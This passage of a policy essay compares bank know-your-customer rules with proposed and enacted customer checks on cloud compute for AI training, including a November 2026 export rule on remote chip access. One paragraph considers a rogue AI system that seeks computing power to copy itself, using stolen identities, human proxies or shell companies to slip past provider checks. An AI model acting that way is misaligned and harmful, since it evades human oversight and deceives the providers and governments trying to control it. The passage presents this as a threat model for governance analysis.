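A provider could instead write consent into its contract. Courts disagree on whether people who click through terms of service have agreed to a search, but a company negotiating a contract worth tens of millions of dollars has lawyers who read it. Consent may therefore be more convincing here than in most cloud cases, though less so if the law makes it a condition of renting any chips. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that restricting the checks to direct buyers of large amounts of computing power would also impose almost no privacy burden on consumers.

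Like banks, cloud providers in the United States can probably be made to report who their customers are and how much computing power they use, but requiring them to decrypt content would face serious constitutional challenges.

### What would a provider be suspicious of?

When a bank reports Larkspur, it suspects a crime. Money laundering means handling the proceeds of other crimes, such as fraud or drug dealing, which lawyers call predicate offences. The bank needn't know which offence produced the money, but it knows that people who commit such offences want to hide where their money came from. A large payment from strangers that leaves for Cyprus the next day is suspicious because it fits that motive.

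Training a large model is usually lawful, and a developer who does it has no particular reason to behave oddly. Most of Egan and Heim's suggested criteria for a high-risk profile concern the customer's identity. They include presence on a sanctions list, unclear funding, internet addresses in a country of concern, and managers affiliated with research institutions there. These criteria may help a provider enforce export controls, but they would do little to identify an American company with respectable owners that was training a dangerous model.

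The criteria about the work itself have a different weakness. One is a request for far more computing power than the leading models of the day require. Each new generation usually needs far more than the last, so any company trying to build the next one would meet this criterion. A provider may also have only three or four frontier customers to compare, all of them unusual, whereas a bank can compare Larkspur with thousands of ordinary businesses. Another criterion is use that doesn't match the stated purpose, such as training by a customer who said it would run a chatbot. That is a better warning sign, but the customer may just have changed its plans.

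A government could ask providers to judge whether a model might be used for harm, but Lu doubts that they could tell with any certainty, particularly if the customer encrypts its data. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help repair or exploit them. Lu adds that compelling a provider to give an opinion on a model's potential for harm would be harder to defend under the First Amendment than compelling it to report a number.

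The best reply is that legislators can create the missing offence. They did this for banks by making structuring a crime even when the cash was honestly earned. A law could likewise forbid developers to train above a threshold without a licence, or to lie to a provider about what they are training. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could then report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Alternatively, providers could report every training run above a threshold, suspicious or not, as banks report large cash transactions. The government would then know that a run was happening, and the provider could leave the judgement about danger to somebody better qualified.

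Egan and Heim also consider that the customer could be an AI system, such as a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They want providers to verify that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. Companies routinely let programs order extra servers when demand rises, so a purchase by software is not suspicious in itself, but a person or company should be responsible for it.

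A customer check is clearly useful here, since an AI system has no passport. But the system might use a stolen identity or get a person to sign for it, and Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that websites already claimed to produce convincing fake identity documents with AI. It might also hide behind a company like Larkspur. The definition of beneficial owner that Egan and Heim use covers only individuals, so if an AI system really controlled the company, the form would have no place to record that. The threshold is a bigger problem. A model needs far fewer chips to run a copy of itself than were needed to train it, so its order would probably be too small to trigger the checks. To catch it, providers would have to do at least basic identity checks on much smaller customers, whom Egan and Heim's frontier threshold was meant to exempt.

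Under current law, the premise holds only for customers whom sanctions or export controls already exclude and for ordinary crimes such as using a stolen identity, not for training itself.

### Can customers leave?

A launderer who finds American banks too strict can try a bank elsewhere. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards to make that harder. Egan and Heim want a similar body for computing power, which would also share information about risks. FATF benefits from most governments wanting to stop organised crime and terrorism, even if they enforce the rules unevenly. A body for computing power would lack that advantage, because many of the same governments want to attract AI companies, and the United States and China each want to lead in AI. Heim and colleagues warn that a government sceptical about AI risks could use light regulation to attract companies, as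 Ireland has used low corporate taxes to attract multinationals.

However, moving a frontier training run abroad takes suitable chips as well as a friendly government. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed the data-centre regions of six large cloud companies in October 2023. They found 101 regions with AI chips, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. Only nine offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, and eight of those were in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The survey did not count the chips in each region and left out those designed by Google, and companies have built a great deal since. But the five companies that owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025 are all American, so US rules could apply to many of their data centres abroad.

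That reach also creates friction, because a provider with data centres in several countries may face contradictory duties, and foreign customers may fear that the checks are a cover for spying. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and US surveillance orders that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Even close allies disagree about privacy. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report on an allied country's customers to that country's government, which would then share some of the information with the US government.

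To keep other countries from undercutting the rules, Egan and Heim discuss a "club" whose members would have access to advanced chips only if they applied the checks. The United States and its allies could enforce this because they control crucial steps in making the chips. The model comes from finance, where a country that ignores FATF's standards risks losing easy access to the American banking system. Egan and Heim would start with diplomacy and threaten to withhold chips only if that failed.

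Heim and colleagues warn that a club could seriously damage the American chip industry and the country's technological lead. It would also work only while its members made the best chips, and every country shut out would have a reason to help build an alternative. Losing access to dollars hurts a bank immediately, but a country that loses access to new chips can keep using the ones it has and may not fall far behind for a year or two.

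Most developers would find it hard to leave the reach of American law today, because few places outside it can host a frontier training run. But strict rules in one country would give others a reason to build data centers that can.

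## What governments have required so far

Attempts to make American cloud companies check their customers began as a response to hacking. In 2020 investigators uncovered the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia entered government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024), work on the requirement stalled early in the Biden administration amid pushback from industry.

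President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 revived the plan and extended it to AI by directing Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Other provisions, which also covered Americans, required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and owners of very large computing clusters to disclose the clusters' location and computing power. The interim definition of such a cluster set a minimum of 10^20 operations a second, roughly the combined 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s.

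### The proposed rule of 2024

In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to carry out the parts of both orders that concerned foreign customers. The identity checks had no minimum size, so Amazon would have had to identify a design studio in Lisbon renting one small server as well as an AI company in Paris renting 20,000 H100s. It would have collected their names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and taken steps to identify their beneficial owners. The rule also covered resellers, which buy computing power from a cloud company and sell it on.

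Only the Paris company's training run would have triggered a report. Amazon would have told Commerce how much computing power the run was expected to use, when it would start and finish, and what was known about the model and the customer's cybersecurity. Like a bank's cash report, the report would have been due even if nothing looked wrong. If Commerce had decided that a customer was a threat, it could have used "special measures" to make Amazon close the account or refuse to open one.

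The proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would not have applied to an American start-up like Marlow AI. Both orders relied heavily on a 1970s law that gives the president emergency powers against threats from abroad, which helps explain this limit. Allison and Triolo warned that heavy use of those powers could invite a court challenge.

Opponents of such identity checks included the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (which represents hosting and cloud companies), the US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Between them, they argued that the checks would be expensive, intrude on customers' privacy, put American providers at a disadvantage and do little to stop abuse. The last objection is plausible for small accounts, since a hacker who needs one server for a week can open an account with someone else's identity. Allison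 and Triolo cite a group of French AI experts who had the opposite worry about competitiveness and told President Macron that the American plans could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere.

The main alternative to identity checks was an abuse-deterrence programme, under which a provider watches for signs of misuse and acts on them, whatever identity the customer has given. The proposal would have let Commerce exempt providers with good programmes from the checks. The exemption makes sense for hacking, because a provider can detect attack traffic leaving its servers. A dangerous training run may give no such sign, so a deterrence programme would be much less effective against it.

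Heim and colleagues would address the complaints about cost and privacy by checking only customers who use compute at the scale of frontier AI. The provider could then leave the Lisbon studio alone and would have the resources to investigate the Paris company properly. But it would also leave most hackers alone, and they were the reason for the 2021 order. No single threshold suits both of the problems Commerce was trying to solve, because they involve very different customers.

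Even for the large customers, Allison and Triolo expected that providers would have to take the customer's word about safety tests and past security breaches.

Allison and Triolo wrote that Commerce aimed to issue final rules by the end of 2024. Commerce had not issued them when Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs. Trump's 2021 order remained, so Commerce could still have required identity checks, but it appears never to have finished the rule.

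### California's attempt

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which came closer to what Egan and Heim had proposed. The bill mostly concerned developers, but one section imposed duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster. The duties applied when any customer, foreign or domestic, used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

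The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and source of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to keep these records for seven years, along with logs of when and from where the customer used the cluster, and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. The bill did not list beneficial owners among the information to collect, so a shell company like Larkspur might have passed the identity check. However, $100 million of spending on chips by such a company would have been hard to overlook.

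Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024. He objected that its threshold covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to the customer checks, but they depended on the same threshold. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but places no duties on the operators of computing clusters.

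### The export rule of November 2026

The U.S. government, meanwhile, had become more concerned about China. It bars sales of the most advanced American AI chips to Chinese companies, but for years it did not stop them from renting the same chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS concluded that its rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed that view in 2014.

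A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

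Suppose Fjell Compute, an imaginary Norwegian data-centre company, orders 5,000 H100s. One of its customers will be Pearl Robotics, a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The rule would work like this:

1. The chip seller must look into Fjell's business, and Fjell must look into who owns or controls Pearl. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so neither can safely avoid asking.
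2. If the seller learns that Pearl will get more than the threshold amount of computing power, it needs a licence before it ships the chips. BIS decides each application on its merits.
3. If Pearl becomes a customer only after the chips have arrived, the duty to get a licence can fall on Fjell, even if Fjell had no part in the original export.
4. If Fjell was already serving Pearl when BIS published the rule, it has 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. Otherwise it may be unable to buy American chips in future.

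There is an exemption for computing used only to run commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, says applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. For a single chip, the measure is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for 989 × 16 = 15,824 units:

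chips needed to reach the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

At 34 percent utilisation, those 758 chips would take a very long time to reach the 10^26 operations in Biden's order:

time = 10^26 ÷ (758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.34) ≈ 3.9 × 10^8 seconds, or a little over 12 years

A customer would need about 38,000 chips, fifty times as many, to finish in 90 days. The rule therefore covers customers far below the frontier. It targets computing power that can train or run advanced models, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it. The threshold is also simpler to apply than the one Egan and Heim proposed, because it depends on how much capacity a customer can use at one time. Fjell doesn't have to add up Pearl's operations over several months or work out whether Pearl is training a model or running one.

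Customers may still try structuring. Pearl could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies and stay below the threshold at every one. The provision on linked data centres makes this harder, because it counts facilities together if they share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole. If Pearl connected its rented chips closely enough to train one model, somebody might have to decide whether this linked the data centres. Pearl would also need more than 50 providers to assemble 38,000 chips in lots of 700.

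### Bank duties in an export law

The rule is most like bank regulation in its search for owners. Pearl's Singapore address doesn't settle which country it belongs to, just as Larkspur's Delaware address didn't show who was behind it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from the listed countries must identify their end users. A bank looks for the person at the end of the ownership chain, but the licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. If a Chinese citizen living in Singapore owned Pearl directly, a bank would record that person as its beneficial owner. Fjell's checks should identify the same person, but that alone would not appear to make a licence necessary.

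Earlier, in January 2026, the US government set conditions for licences to sell certain advanced chips in China. According to the Federal Register, one condition requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese data centre that buys chips under such a licence must therefore screen its own customers for the US government. American inspectors will presumably find this screening harder to check than the records of an American bank.

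In other respects the November rule has little in common with bank regulation. It licenses the movement of chips, and the main threat to a foreign data centre is being denied more of them. A bank must report suspicions whatever the customer's nationality, but this rule contains no general duty to report a suspicious training run. If Pearl were British or American, it could rent 50,000 chips from Fjell to train a dangerous model without triggering the remote-access controls. The rule also appears not to cover a data centre in Virginia that buys its chips in the United States, because it exports nothing.

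The rule also does not make the chip seller independent of its customers. Enforcement can take a long time, as the case of Megaspeed shows. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and ABC News reports that US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia refused service, as a bank might, only after that request, putting Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still criticising Commerce for being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

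### Early reactions, and Congress

The Treasury, which runs the bank regulator FinCEN, wrote the November rule with the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will still have to handle the licence applications.

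Morrison Foerster advises data-centre companies to consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the threshold and the counting of linked sites to be key issues in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. It also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", which matters to companies that relied on the 2009 opinion when they signed their contracts. China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

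Congress may give the policy a firmer legal basis through the Remote Access Security Act, which would confirm that BIS can control the remote use of chips as well as their export. The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, then passed a revised one in January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the bill has support from both parties but faces opposition from industry groups and from foreign governments wary of such a broad power. By contrast, the think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

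The bill would mainly give BIS authority, so how closely it followed the bank model would depend on the rules BIS wrote. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), written for the law firm Crowell, says companies should expect to need enhanced due diligence, customer verification and records of individual transactions.

The remote-access bill is most likely to become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The law firm Freshfields thought it had a meaningful chance of passing, either alone or in that package. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which reports this citing Politico, does not specify whether the remote-access bill is one of them.

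### Overseeing developers directly

China already has a general identity rule like the one for banks. Its 2015 Counter-Terrorism Law requires internet companies, along with banks, hotels and car-rental firms, to verify customers' identities and turn away anyone who refuses to identify themselves. The law is not aimed at AI and has no compute threshold. Britain and the European Union have cybersecurity rules for cloud companies, which correspond to the securing role that Heim and colleagues describe.

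The EU places its requirements for the largest models on developers. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model's training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must also test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers count their own operations under the Act, and a compute provider's billing records would be a useful check on that count.

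The United States has also tried direct oversight by voluntary agreement. In 2023, leading AI and cloud companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration. According to Allison and Triolo, most if not all of the important AI companies in Europe and similar democracies agreed as part of these commitments to share detailed information about model training with the US government.

Outside auditors who inspect developers could fill the largest gap in the bank model, because they could examine companies like Google that own their chips as well as those that rent. They could also ask whether a model is dangerous and how the company tested it, which a provider cannot learn from power readings. But if developers chose and paid their auditors, the auditors would have a conflict of interest much like a bank's. An auditor would also see only the companies that hired it, so if an unknown developer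 rented 40,000 chips, its provider might be the only outsider to know.

In 2024, Allison and Triolo suggested a way to combine the two. Developers would report large training runs to their own governments, and cloud companies would only confirm that the developers had done so. The provider would need to know only that the run was large enough to report and that the developer had reported it, so it would not have to judge the model or pass on its customer's secrets.
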